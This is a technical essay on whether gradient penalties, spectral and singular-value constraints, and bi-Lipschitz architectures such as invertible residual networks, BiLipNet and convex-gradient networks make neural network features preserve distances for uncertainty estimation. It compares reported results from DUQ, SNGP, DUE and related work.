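Liu and colleagues state that their theorem requires inputs and features of equal dimension, and van Amersfoort and colleagues name downsampling as a reason why DUE's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct. But Liu and colleagues also write that spectral normalization guarantees distance preservation globally, while data augmentation does so only locally. A global guarantee is impossible for a network with 3,072 inputs and 640 features.

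### Finite datasets and low-dimensional surfaces

The usual reply is that a network need not preserve distances between all possible arrays of pixels. Liu and colleagues argue that real data lie on a surface of much lower dimension, and that a map can approximately preserve distances even when it greatly reduces the dimension.

On a finite set of images, any map that gives each image different features has a positive lower Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest ratio of feature distance to input distance over all pairs. This constant can be well above zero. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, which form about 1.8 billion pairs. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, some linear map from 3,072 to 640 numbers keeps every one of these distances between about 0.75 and 1.2 times its original value, a distortion of 1.6.

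An uncertainty estimate, however, has to work on inputs outside the set. A suitable random matrix, drawn independently of the data, would also keep a new image's distances to all 60,000 images in the set within those limits more than 99.99% of the time. Training does not ensure this, because it selects features that separate the labels and may discard the directions in which an unfamiliar input differs from those images.

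Whitney's embedding theorem covers some infinite sets of inputs. If the inputs form a smooth, closed and bounded surface of d dimensions, almost every linear map to 2d + 1 dimensions is bi-Lipschitz on it, so 640 features are enough for a surface of up to 319 dimensions. A trained network has a lower constant L1 on such a surface only if every small step along the surface moves the features by at least L1 times the step's length, and distant parts of the surface don't have features that are close together. A norm bound on the weights guarantees neither condition, so someone would have to check both on the trained network.

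The surface must also contain the unfamiliar inputs. Images of random noise vary in all 3,072 dimensions, so no surface of 319 dimensions can contain them all. Preserving distances among familiar inputs does not guarantee preserving their distances to unfamiliar ones. If one coordinate never varies in the training data, a map that drops it preserves every distance between training examples, but changing only that coordinate does not change the output.

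## Two-sided gradient penalties

A gradient penalty acts on the whole network's function, whereas spectral normalization limits each layer separately and relies on skip connections for the lower bound. At each training step, it measures how steeply the network's output changes around a sample of inputs and adds a loss term that grows as this steepness moves away from a target. The method does not require a particular architecture, which Postels and colleagues consider its advantage over spectral normalization.

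### A penalty for image generators

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-sided gradient penalty for training a critic, a network that scores images while a generator learns to produce images with high scores. Among critics whose upper Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the largest difference between the average scores of real and generated images measures how far apart the two distributions are. Earlier work had enforced this limit by clipping every weight to a small range, but Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions.

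The gradient ∇D(x) contains the derivative of the critic's score D(x) with respect to each pixel value. Its length is the steepest rate at which the score can change near x. The penalty is

10·(|∇D(x)| − 1)²,

where x is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. A gradient of length 1.5 adds 2.5 to the loss, and so does one of length 0.5.

The Lipschitz constraint only justifies penalizing gradients with norm above 1. Gulrajani and colleagues also penalize smaller gradients because they proved that an optimal critic has gradients of norm 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data. This two-sided penalty did slightly better than a one-sided one in early trials, though they did not investigate the difference fully. The theorem only loosely supports the method, because it concerns lines between points matched by an optimal transport plan between the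 two distributions, while the algorithm pairs points at random.

This reasoning does not apply to a classifier, because there is no theorem that the best feature extractor has gradients of length 1. In uncertainty estimation, the penalty on gradients shorter than 1 is instead meant to keep the network sensitive to its input.

Gulrajani and colleagues also removed batch normalization from the critic, because the penalty applies to each input separately and batch normalization makes each output depend on the other inputs in the batch. They recommend replacing it with layer normalization. Layer normalization suits a critic, which needs only an upper bound, but it does not suit the main path of a feature extractor.

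### The formula in DUQ

DUQ gives each class c a score that depends on the distance between the input's features and the class centroid e_c:

K_c(x) = exp(−|W_c·f(x) − e_c|² / (2nσ²)).

Here W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates of the centroid and σ is a length-scale. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, and a low highest score means high uncertainty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add up the scores of all the classes and penalize the gradient of the sum:

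λ·(|∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)|² − 1)².

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hofman and colleagues, whose 2026 library still includes DUQ, use 0.5.

DUQ squares the gradient's length before subtracting 1, so at length 2 the unweighted penalty is (4 − 1)² = 9, compared with (2 − 1)² = 1 in the original form. The difference matters more when the length s is near zero. As s shrinks to 0, the slope of the original penalty approaches −2, so training keeps pushing the length up strongly. The slope of DUQ's penalty is 4s(s² − 1), which is −0.40 at s = 0.1 and vanishes at s = 0, so the penalty does little to restore a gradient that has almost completely collapsed.

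Penalizing the gradient of the summed scores is also an indirect way to control the features. Suppose only one class matters, and let r be the feature distance to its centroid in units where the score is exp(−r²/2). The score changes by r·exp(−r²/2) per unit of r, which is 0.10 at r = 0.1, 0.61 at r = 1 and 0.03 at r = 3. The penalty is zero when the score's gradient with respect to the input has length 1, which requires r to change by at least 10, 1.6 and 30 per unit of input distance at those three points. Features can therefore change with the input at very different rates and still have zero penalty.

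At the centroid itself, the score is flat however fast the features move. The classification loss pulls training examples towards their centroids, so it works against the penalty. Scores can also cancel halfway between two centroids, where a step towards one raises its score as fast as it lowers the other's. The sum does not change, so the penalty does not reflect how quickly the features may be moving there.

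In a DUQ model with ten classes, the sum of the scores never exceeds 10. For the penalty to be zero everywhere, the gradient of this sum would need to have length 1 everywhere. But a smooth function with such a gradient on an unbounded space increases without limit along its steepest path, so no smooth DUQ model can have zero penalty everywhere. Training can at most make the penalty low on the training inputs.

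A more direct version penalizes the network's Jacobian J. Postels and colleagues describe DUQ's penalty in this form:

λ·(‖J‖_F − 1)².

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, or equivalently of its squared singular values. Gram iteration starts from this norm. For a network with a single output, it is the length of the gradient. Penalizing the Frobenius norm of the features' Jacobian avoids the flat spots and cancellations of the summed scores.

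Neither formula constrains individual layers, although the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes DUQ's penalty as meant to keep the Lipschitz constant of layers at 1. One layer could stretch every distance tenfold and the next could shrink it by the same factor without changing either penalty.

### What a penalty of zero allows

If the Frobenius norm is 1 at every point of the input space, the network's upper Lipschitz constant is at most 1, because the largest singular value can't exceed the Frobenius norm. There is no matching lower bound. The map

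(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, 0)

has the same Jacobian everywhere, with a single 1 and three zeros. Its Frobenius norm is 1 and its penalty is zero, but it discards x₂ completely. The norm adds up what happens in all directions, so one well-preserved direction can make up for any number of lost ones.

In a network with 3,072 inputs and 640 features, a Frobenius norm of 1 implies only that the largest singular value is at least 1/√640 ≈ 0.04. At each point, the features must respond to changes in at least one input direction but may ignore the other 3,071. The identity map, which loses nothing, has a Frobenius norm of √3,072 ≈ 55 and would incur a large penalty. The scale itself is harmless, since a later layer can undo it. DUQ's own penalty has the same weakness, because the gradient of a sum is a single vector. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular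 to that vector.

Controlling every direction would still not be enough. The map

t → (cos t, sin t)

wraps a line around a circle. Its derivative (−sin t, cos t) has length 1 for every t, and the input has only one direction to lose. Nearby inputs stay almost exactly as far apart as they were: two inputs 0.1 apart have outputs 0.09996 apart. Yet 0 and 2π, which are more than 6 units apart, both go to the point (1, 0). A derivative describes what a map does to very small steps, and a map can preserve all of those while bringing distant inputs together.

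For some maps, local control does give a global guarantee. If the input and output spaces have the same dimension, and every singular value of a smooth map's Jacobian is at least s > 0 over the whole space, a theorem of Hadamard implies that the map is invertible and that its lower constant is at least s. The theorem does not apply to the circle map, which goes from one dimension to two, or to an image classifier, which reduces dimension. A Frobenius norm also does not bound the smallest singular value from below.

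The penalty also constrains the gradient only at the inputs where training evaluates it. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers and f(t) = sin(2πt)/(2π). The derivative, cos(2πt), is 1 at every whole number, so the penalty on the training set is zero. But f is 0 at every whole number, so it maps all the training inputs to the same output. Sampling more points would reveal the problem in this example. With inputs of 3,072 pixel values, however, no practical sample covers the space, and the unfamiliar inputs that matter most for uncertainty are the least likely to be in the sample.

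A two-sided gradient penalty therefore constrains the feature extractor at best near the sampled inputs, and it may not control every direction there. Contractive residual blocks have a lower Lipschitz bound that holds for all pairs of inputs, but even a penalty of zero does not guarantee such a bound.

### Evidence from DUQ

The penalty guarantees little, but it may still help. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as the OOD data. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. It made little difference when they trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

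Both CIFAR-10 models have the same output layer, so the penalty accounts for the gain. It is less clear which half of the penalty does. A two-sided penalty discourages both steep and shallow gradients, and the improvement could come from smoothness alone. The one-sided version in the DUQ paper,

λ·max(0, |∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)|² − 1),

would separate the two explanations. It is zero for a network that gives every input the same output, while the two-sided version charges such a network λ.

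Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare the one-sided and two-sided penalties only on the two-moons problem, in which the classes are interlocking crescents in the plane. The two-sided penalty does better there. But only one direction in the plane is perpendicular to the gradient, while the input space of CIFAR-10 has 3,071 such directions, so a penalty that keeps a two-dimensional model sensitive could do much less for an image classifier. Testing a one-sided penalty on CIFAR-10 would have been far more informative.

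Postels and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty gives better uncertainty estimates. They trained DUQ on MNIST with different penalty strengths λ, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well the model's uncertainty ranked wrong answers above right ones. Stronger penalties tended to give worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.83 between λ and ranking quality. The test measured error detection on rotated digits rather than OOD detection, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more distance preservation is better.

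On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, DUQ's uncertainty separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.773, slightly below the 0.782 of an ordinary softmax network.

### Differentiating through a gradient

Ordinary training runs the network forwards to compute the loss, then backwards to find how the loss depends on each weight. A gradient penalty needs an extra backward pass to find how the output depends on the input. The penalty is computed from the result, so training must also differentiate this extra pass with respect to the weights.

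Training with this penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. For example, a network with two weights and no activation function computes w₂·w₁·x, so its input gradient is w₁·w₂. The penalty (w₁w₂ − 1)² has the derivative 2(w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂ with respect to w₁. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the gradient is 2, the penalty is 1 and the derivative is 2, so gradient descent reduces w₁. In a deep network, the input gradient is a long product of matrices and activation slopes, and the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass to differentiate it.

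Postels and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the work of backpropagation. The increase measured in the DUQ paper is larger. One pass through the training data took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty and 103 seconds with it, so almost all of the extra time comes from the penalty rather than the centroids.

Computing the exact Frobenius norm of a whole feature vector's Jacobian takes one backward pass per feature, or 640 for SNGP's image network. Summing the class scores first reduces this to one pass. A random combination of the features also needs only one pass and gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the squared norm.

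A year after DUQ, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared it with their newer model, DUE, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and SVHN for OOD detection:

| Model | Training time | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax network | 1× | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 3.5× | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1× | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 1× | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5× | 96.6% | 0.967 |

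DUQ's AUROC was 0.008 higher than the standard network's. This gain may be due to chance, since it is no larger than the standard error of the standard network's AUROC. DUQ matched SNGP's AUROC but had lower accuracy and took 3.5 times as long to train.

The comparison with the standard network does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because DUQ also replaces the softmax layer with centroids and trains with a different loss. The two DUQ runs in the original paper are better evidence of how much the penalty reduces accuracy. The drop there was one percentage point, compared with 1.3 in this table for the penalty and the other changes together.

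### Unstable training

Other groups had more trouble with DUQ than its inventors did. In the first version of their study, Postels and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and got 77.2% accuracy with DUQ and 84.5% with softmax. They described DUQ as prone to training instabilities. In a later version with a 50-layer network, the gap was smaller, with DUQ at 86.0% and softmax at 88.2%. Both softmax figures are well below the 96.2% in the table above, so neither experiment is likely to show DUQ at its best.

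Postels and colleagues found that DUQ failed to converge on two harder tasks, CIFAR-100 and semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). They attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to DUQ's centroids, which are running averages updated during training and become very noisy with 100 classes and only 600 images per class.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports a similar failure with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but names the gradient penalty as the likely cause. Replacing it with spectral normalization helped, although the model still needed a carefully chosen length-scale, momentum and learning rate. Trained from start to finish, this version of DUQ scored 88.7 ± 6.3 at detecting SVHN images, while DDU scored 89.6 ± 1.6.

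The spread of 6.3 points suggests that both explanations are partly right. Removing the penalty made training possible, but the results still varied about four times as much as DDU's, so the penalty can't have been the only source of instability.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues abandoned the penalty in DUE. They write that its effectiveness and the stability of training are sensitive to its weight in the loss, and that spectral normalization with residual connections is faster and prevents collapse more effectively in practice.

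### Limiting singular values from both sides

A penalty can also act on the weights, where it needs no second differentiation and does not depend on which inputs training samples. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* uses such a penalty in a neural process, a model that predicts the output for a new input from a set of labelled examples. For each layer, it adds

max(0, λ₁ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ₂)²

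to the loss, where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the weight matrix. The experiments on regression use λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 1. A layer with singular values between these limits incurs no penalty, and one whose smallest value is 0.04 adds 0.0036. The network uses leaky ReLU, because ordinary ReLU would remove the lower bound whatever the weights were.

This method is appealing because it doesn't need skip connections. If a layer does not reduce dimension and its matrix has a smallest singular value of 0.1, the matrix shrinks distances by at most a factor of ten. Three such matrices in a row have a lower constant of at least 0.001 and an upper constant of at most 1. Placing two leaky ReLUs between them, with the usual slope of 0.01, would reduce the guaranteed lower constant to 10⁻⁷, which is positive but too small to be useful.

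Even this guarantee requires the penalty to be exactly zero, and the penalty is only one term in the loss. Its gradient with respect to the smallest singular value grows in magnitude as that value falls, but with λ₁ = 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, the magnitude never exceeds 0.2, even when that value is zero. If shrinking the singular value reduces the rest of the loss at a faster rate, training can still drive the value to zero.

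The singular value estimates are also optimistic. The method estimates only the largest and smallest singular values, using 5 to 10 steps of an iterative algorithm. Like power iteration, this algorithm can underestimate the largest value. It can also overestimate the smallest, so its errors can hide violations of both the upper and lower bounds. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* acknowledges that the model is occasionally overconfident because the constraint is approximate.

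Layers that reduce dimension are a more basic problem. The method computes σ_min from WWᵀ or WᵀW, whichever is smaller. For the matrix that sends (a, b, c) to (a, b), WWᵀ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so both singular values are 1 and the penalty is zero. The matrix discards c, but the calculation misses this because it covers only the directions that can affect the output.

In the regression experiments, the constrained network widens its input, for example from 21 dimensions to 128, so a positive lower Lipschitz constant is possible. The image experiments use VGG-16, a network without skip connections, and a final layer that maps 512 features to 256. That layer must discard at least 256 directions even if its penalty is zero.

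The same work compares several regularizers within one model, a cleaner test than comparing DUQ with a softmax network. The familiar images come from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images from CIFAR-100. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, also summarizes how well the uncertainty scores separate the two.

| Regularizer | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 0.042 | 87.85 |
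| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.90% | 0.032 | 88.92 |
| Orthogonal (pushes all singular values to one common value) | 90.96% | 0.034 | 88.64 |
| Spectral (limits only the largest singular value) | 91.42% | 0.015 | 89.73 |
| Singular values limited from both sides | 91.97% | 0.011 | 90.58 |

The gradient penalty improved OOD detection by about 1.1 points and reduced accuracy the most. Bounding the singular values from above and below improved detection by 2.7 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The spectral regularizer achieved 1.9 points, even though it provides no lower bound in this network, which has no skip connections. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from limiting how much the network stretches distances, with at most 0.9 points coming from the extra term against collapse.

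## Networks that are bi-Lipschitz by construction

Several architectures have bounds that hold for every setting of the weights, so training cannot violate them. These architectures are harder to use for image classification, because a classifier normally ends with far fewer features than the image has pixel values.

### Invertible residual networks as classifiers

The invertible residual networks of Behrmann and colleagues keep each residual branch contractive by bounding the norm of every convolution by a constant c below 1. For CIFAR-10 classification, the network first adds 13 channels of zeros to the three colour channels, which leaves all distances unchanged and gives 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 values. The added channels make the later layers wider, and accuracy falls by about two percentage points without them. Where an ordinary network would use a stride of 2, this one preserves the number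 of dimensions by moving the four pixels of each 2 × 2 window into separate channels. The array becomes 16 × 16 × 64 and later 8 × 8 × 256, still with 16,384 values. ActNorm replaces batch normalization.

The appendix describes 39 residual blocks with three convolutions each, so the branch constant is at most α = c³. The last column of the table gives the resulting lower constant, (1 − c³)^39, leaving aside the ActNorm scales. (The main text mentions 54 blocks, which would make these constants smaller still.)

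| Norm bound c | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 | Guaranteed lower constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.69% | 23.97% | None |
| 0.9 | 6.78% | 24.58% | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.8 | 6.86% | 24.99% | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.7 | 6.93% | 25.99% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.6 | 7.72% | 27.30% | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 8.71% | 29.45% | 0.005 |

At c = 0.9, the constraint has almost no effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy, but the resulting guarantee is almost useless. With c = 0.005, accuracy drops by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100. The constraint was active in these networks, since the exact spectral norms after training were close to c. In the unconstrained network, about two thirds of the layers had norms well above 1.

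The architecture itself can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard 164-layer residual network of similar size had an error of 5.50%, 1.2 points lower than the invertible design without any norm bound. On CIFAR-100, the standard network was slightly worse.

Invertible networks can in principle save memory during training, because they can recompute each layer's input from its output instead of storing every layer's output for the backward pass, as training normally does. Invertible residual networks don't benefit much from this, because inverting each block takes many iterations. They store their activations like any other network, and the number of values never decreases from layer to layer. An ordinary network that starts with 16,384 values and doubles its channels at each of two strided layers ends with 4,096. Keeping all the values also quadruples the number of channels at each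 downsampling step, which multiplies the weights of a full 3 × 3 convolution by 16 unless the branch is narrower inside. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) describes a different type of invertible network, modelled on a 50-layer residual network, that needs about twice the parameters and computation of the original.

### Invertible networks that nearly collapse

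A network can be invertible and still have a lower constant close to zero. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found this in trained classifiers built from coupling blocks. A coupling block splits the features into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with

s(x₁)·x₂ + t(x₁),

where s and t are small networks and s is never zero. The block is easy to invert, because x₁ is still available: subtract t(x₁) and divide by s(x₁).

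However, s(x₁) can be tiny. Suppose that s(x₁) = 0.1 and t(x₁) = 0.123456789 in every block, and that each block changes the same part. Two inputs with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 2 are then 10⁻⁸ apart after eight blocks. This is less than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size, so the two values may round to the same number. The study calls this an exploding inverse, because undoing the shrinkage magnifies every rounding error.

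Blocks that only add t(x₁), with s fixed at 1, do not have this problem. If t has upper constant T, the block and its inverse both have upper constants of at most 1 + T, so the block's lower constant is at least 1/(1 + T). For T = 2 this is 1/3, whereas a general residual block with a branch constant of 2 has no guaranteed lower constant. The additive block has one because x₁ passes through unchanged and inputs with the same x₁ have the same amount added to x₂.

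On CIFAR-10, a classifier with learned scaling reached 89.07% accuracy, but the smallest singular value of its Jacobian was 1.9 × 10⁻¹². A network's lower constant cannot exceed this value, so the network was invertible in theory but not in practice. The additive version had a similar accuracy, 89.73%, but a smallest singular value of 0.061, so the near-collapse could not be detected from accuracy.

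Penalizing how far the map and its inverse move slightly perturbed points raised the unstable classifier's smallest singular value to 0.096 without reducing accuracy, and training took 1.26 times as long. But like a gradient penalty, this penalty acts only near the training data, and inverses can also explode on unfamiliar inputs. Glow, a generative model with scaled coupling blocks, reconstructed CIFAR-10 images accurately after training on them. When Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues gave it other inputs, its reconstructions overflowed to infinity for all random-noise images, 37% of texture photographs and 25% of photographs of places. A generative model with contractive residual blocks had no such failures on any of the eight datasets they tested.

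### BiLipNet

Spectral normalization usually restricts contractive residual blocks more than necessary, because the product of the layer norms is a loose bound on a block's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes an alternative, LipSDP, which derives inequalities from the shape of the activation functions and estimates the constant by solving an optimization problem over matrices. Doing this at every training step would be too slow for large networks. In *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) instead construct the weights of their network, BiLipNet, so that an inequality of this kind always holds.

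Its main component is a layer F(x) = μx + H(x), where H is a small network that is monotone:

(H(x) − H(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y.

The change in H therefore never points against the change in the input and cannot cancel the term μ(x − y), so the layer's lower constant is at least μ. If H has an upper constant of at most ν − μ, the layer's upper constant is at most ν.

With one hidden layer, the construction is H(x) = UᵀΛσ(Ux + b), where Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and σ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU. Each hidden unit computes the input's component along some direction and adds a multiple of that direction to the output. Because σ never decreases, a larger component never produces a smaller multiple. In one dimension, μ = 0.1 and H(x) = 9.9·ReLU(x) give a layer with slope 0.1 for negative inputs and 10 for positive ones, so the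 slopes of a single layer can span the entire range from μ to ν.

With several hidden layers, let U hold the weights from the input to the hidden units, W those between hidden layers and Y those from the hidden units to the output. The bounds hold if

Y = UᵀΛ and 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (2/(ν − μ))·YᵀY has no negative eigenvalues.

Training doesn't need to check this condition because it holds for any values of the parameters, which are unconstrained matrices. The Cayley transform converts these into matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and multiplying and scaling those gives U, W and Y. Every layer that satisfies the condition can be built this way. For wide, deep branches, this method takes about 1.5 times as many parameters as spectral normalization.

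The proof also implies that F(x) − ½(μ + ν)x has an upper constant of at most ½(ν − μ). With μ = 1 − c and ν = 1 + c, F(x) − x has an upper constant of at most c. A single BiLipNet layer with these bounds is therefore a residual block with a contractive branch, and it can't compute anything that such a block could not. The BiLipNet condition does give a better certificate, because it accounts for how the layers fit together and so lets training use more of the allowed constant c.

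Stacked residual blocks leave more of the range unused because their bounds multiply, whereas a single deep monotone layer can be assigned the whole range. BiLipNet also places orthogonal layers, which preserve all distances, before and after each monotone layer. A monotone layer rotates the difference between two inputs by less than 90 degrees, and the orthogonal layers allow larger rotations without adding distortion.

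### BiLipNet and SNGP with equal bounds

Wang and colleagues compared BiLipNet with SNGP on the two moons dataset, giving both models the same certified bounds. SNGP had three residual blocks, so the bounds were (1 − c)³ and (1 + c)³. Both models mapped the two coordinates to 128 dimensions, had about 233,000 parameters and ended in a Gaussian process. The OOD points formed a small cluster below the crescents.

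At c = 0.1 the bounds are 0.729 and 1.331, a distortion of 1.8. SNGP did not completely separate the OOD points from the training data, but BiLipNet did. BiLipNet's uncertainty map looked much like that of SNGP at c = 0.9, where the allowed distortion is 6,859. The evidence is pictures, with no detection scores.

For images, they divided each network into three components and gave each component the same bounds as four residual blocks, (1 − c)⁴ and (1 + c)⁴. They removed batch normalization from SNGP's branches, which would have invalidated the bounds, and reduced the width so that both networks had about 14 million parameters. BiLipNet still needed more GPU memory than SNGP because it applies the Cayley transform to convolutions using Fourier transforms. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs.

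| c | Distortion allowed per component | CIFAR-10: SNGP | CIFAR-10: BiLipNet | CIFAR-100: SNGP | CIFAR-100: BiLipNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18.6 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 26.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.65 | 494 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 million | 76.7% | 86.2% | 36.9% | 51.0% |

BiLipNet, with a distortion of 18.6, was more accurate than SNGP, with a distortion of 2.3 million. It was also better calibrated on CIFAR-10, with calibration errors of 0.010 to 0.020 compared with 0.057 to 0.069. On CIFAR-100 its calibration error was nearly twice as high as SNGP's, at 0.194 to 0.230 compared with 0.101 to 0.131, though Wang and colleagues call it slightly higher.

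The better certificate probably doesn't explain the whole accuracy gap. The invertible residual networks of Behrmann and colleagues also rely on products of spectral norms, and they reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 at c = 0.9 and 91.3% at c = 0.5. They were deeper than the modified SNGP and used ActNorm in place of batch normalization, while SNGP had its normalization layers removed without a replacement. With batch normalization restored, SNGP lost the guarantee but scored between 61.9% and 72.3% on CIFAR-100, well above BiLipNet. BiLipNet did better only on corrupted images at c = 0.35, with 41.1% compared with 37.0%.

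The image experiments also did not test OOD detection, meaning whether the network is more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, though they are good evidence that a tighter certificate leaves a constrained network more freedom to learn.

### Gradients of convex functions

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, set both constants for a whole network at once, without bounding its layers. They start from a network G(y) with a single output that is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is flat in every direction. Non-negative weights between hidden layers and suitable activation functions ensure this. Adding a quadratic term gives F(y) = G(y) + |y|²/(2β), which curves upwards by at least 1/β everywhere. For each input x, the model finds the y that maximises

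x·y − F(y)

and outputs y + αx.

At the maximum, the gradient of F at y equals x. Since F has curvature of at least 1/β, moving y changes this gradient by at least 1/β times the distance moved, so moving x changes y by at most β times as much. Because F is convex, the change in y never has a negative inner product with the change in x. The output therefore has a lower constant of at least α and an upper constant of at most α + β.

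In one dimension with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, if G is zero, then y = 1.5x and the output is 2x, so the slope equals the upper bound. If G(y) = 50y², then y is about 0.01x and the output is about 0.51x, so the slope is just above the lower bound. Training changes the curvature of G, which moves the slope between the two bounds.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested how much of the allowed range each design can use by training models on a function that jumps by 1 at x = 0. No continuous model can fit the jump exactly, so each should be as steep there as its upper bound L permits. The table gives each model's steepest slope as a share of L.

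| Model | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 80.1% | 68.9% | 32.5% |
| Orthogonal layers | 75.1% | 48.9% | 14.6% |
| BiLipNet | 98.0% | 58.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient of a convex function | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

BiLipNet did worse than spectral normalization at L = 10 and L = 50. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues with bounds of 0.1 and 10, a BiLipNet with one monotone layer came much closer to the limit than spectrally normalized networks. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi suggest that composing many layers makes BiLipNet less tight, so its advantage may depend on how the designer divides the range among layers.

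The convex construction can represent a narrower range of functions. The gradient of a convex function cannot rotate its input, so it cannot compute the map that sends (a, b) to (−b, a), even though that map preserves every distance. Stacking several such networks would remove the restriction but bring back the products of bounds. The model must also solve an optimization problem for every input, and one iteration takes roughly ten times as much computation as a pass through an ordinary network. In practice the solver stops after finitely many steps. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove an upper bound that holds at each step, but they prove the lower bound only in the limit, though experiments suggest that it behaves similarly before then.

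They also put their network into DUQ in place of the gradient penalty. After training on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits rose from 0.862 to 0.896, the AUROC for notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts, rose from 0.900 to 0.964, and accuracy rose by one point. But this experiment used α = 0 and β = 3, which sets an upper constant of 3 and no positive lower constant, so the improvement is not evidence that a guaranteed lower bound helps. They tried BiLipNet in DUQ as well, but found no settings that made it competitive.

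### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix preserves every distance because its singular values are all 1. The Cayley transform produces such matrices from unconstrained numbers. In two dimensions, it turns a single number a into a rotation by 2·arctan(a), which is 90 degrees for a = 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that formulas of this kind add little to training time, and that the product of layer bounds becomes a meaningful certificate when the layers are orthogonal.

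The choice of activation function also matters, because ReLU shortens any vector with negative entries. GroupSort, a common replacement, sorts the numbers within small groups, for example turning (1, 3) into (3, 1). Sorting only rearranges entries, so it preserves the vector's length and, almost everywhere, the length of gradients in the backward pass.

GroupSort preserves lengths but not all distances. It gives (1, 3) and (3, 1) the same output, although they are 2.8 apart. It almost always preserves small differences, but it folds the space along the line where the two numbers are equal. A stack of orthogonal layers with GroupSort therefore has an upper constant of 1 but no positive lower constant, so it is smooth but can collapse different inputs to the same output. Using leaky ReLU instead would give a positive lower constant, but that constant would shrink with every layer.

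Certified robustness, the main use of these networks, does not require the missing lower constant. If the highest class score exceeds the next by 2 and the network's upper constant is 1, no input change shorter than √2 can alter the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a network provides this certificate from a single forward pass.

### A proof that uses both constants

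In robot motion planning, both constants appear directly in the guarantee. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (Liu, Wang and Manchester, 2026) trains a BiLipNet g to map an irregular safe region onto a round ball. A straight line between any two points of a ball stays inside it. The planner draws the line from the robot's position to its goal in the ball, then maps it back to a curved path inside the safe region.

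On the line, the distance to the goal shrinks at rate λ. Mapping back magnifies distances by at most 1/μ, so for a ball of radius 1 the robot's speed is at most 2λ/μ. Its distance from the goal after time t is at most (ν/μ)·e^(−λt) times the initial distance. With μ = 0.5, ν = 2 and λ = 1, the speed is at most 4, and the robot is never more than four times its starting distance from the goal. If the goal moves with speed b, the tracking error eventually falls to at most (ν/μ)·(b/λ), or 4b in this example.

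The proof concerns the region that g maps onto the ball, and the network learns this region from samples. In a test on a two-dimensional corridor, with 2,500 safe and 2,500 unsafe sample points, the planner produced safe paths to a goal that was not in the training data. The method does not yet cover regions with holes, such as a room with a pillar in the middle.

### When the number of features falls

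The motion planner maps two coordinates to two coordinates, so it loses no dimensions. An image classifier with fewer features than pixel values cannot have a positive lower constant over the whole input space, whatever its design.

In the invertible residual network, the guarantee extends to the 8 × 8 × 256 array. Batch normalization, an activation function and average pooling then reduce this array to 256 features. An output layer would keep the guarantee if it measured distances in the full array, but not if it used the 256 features. The bounds in the BiLipNet image experiments apply to each of the three components, not to the whole network. The convex construction naturally produces as many outputs as inputs. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi extend it to unequal numbers, but the same limit applies.

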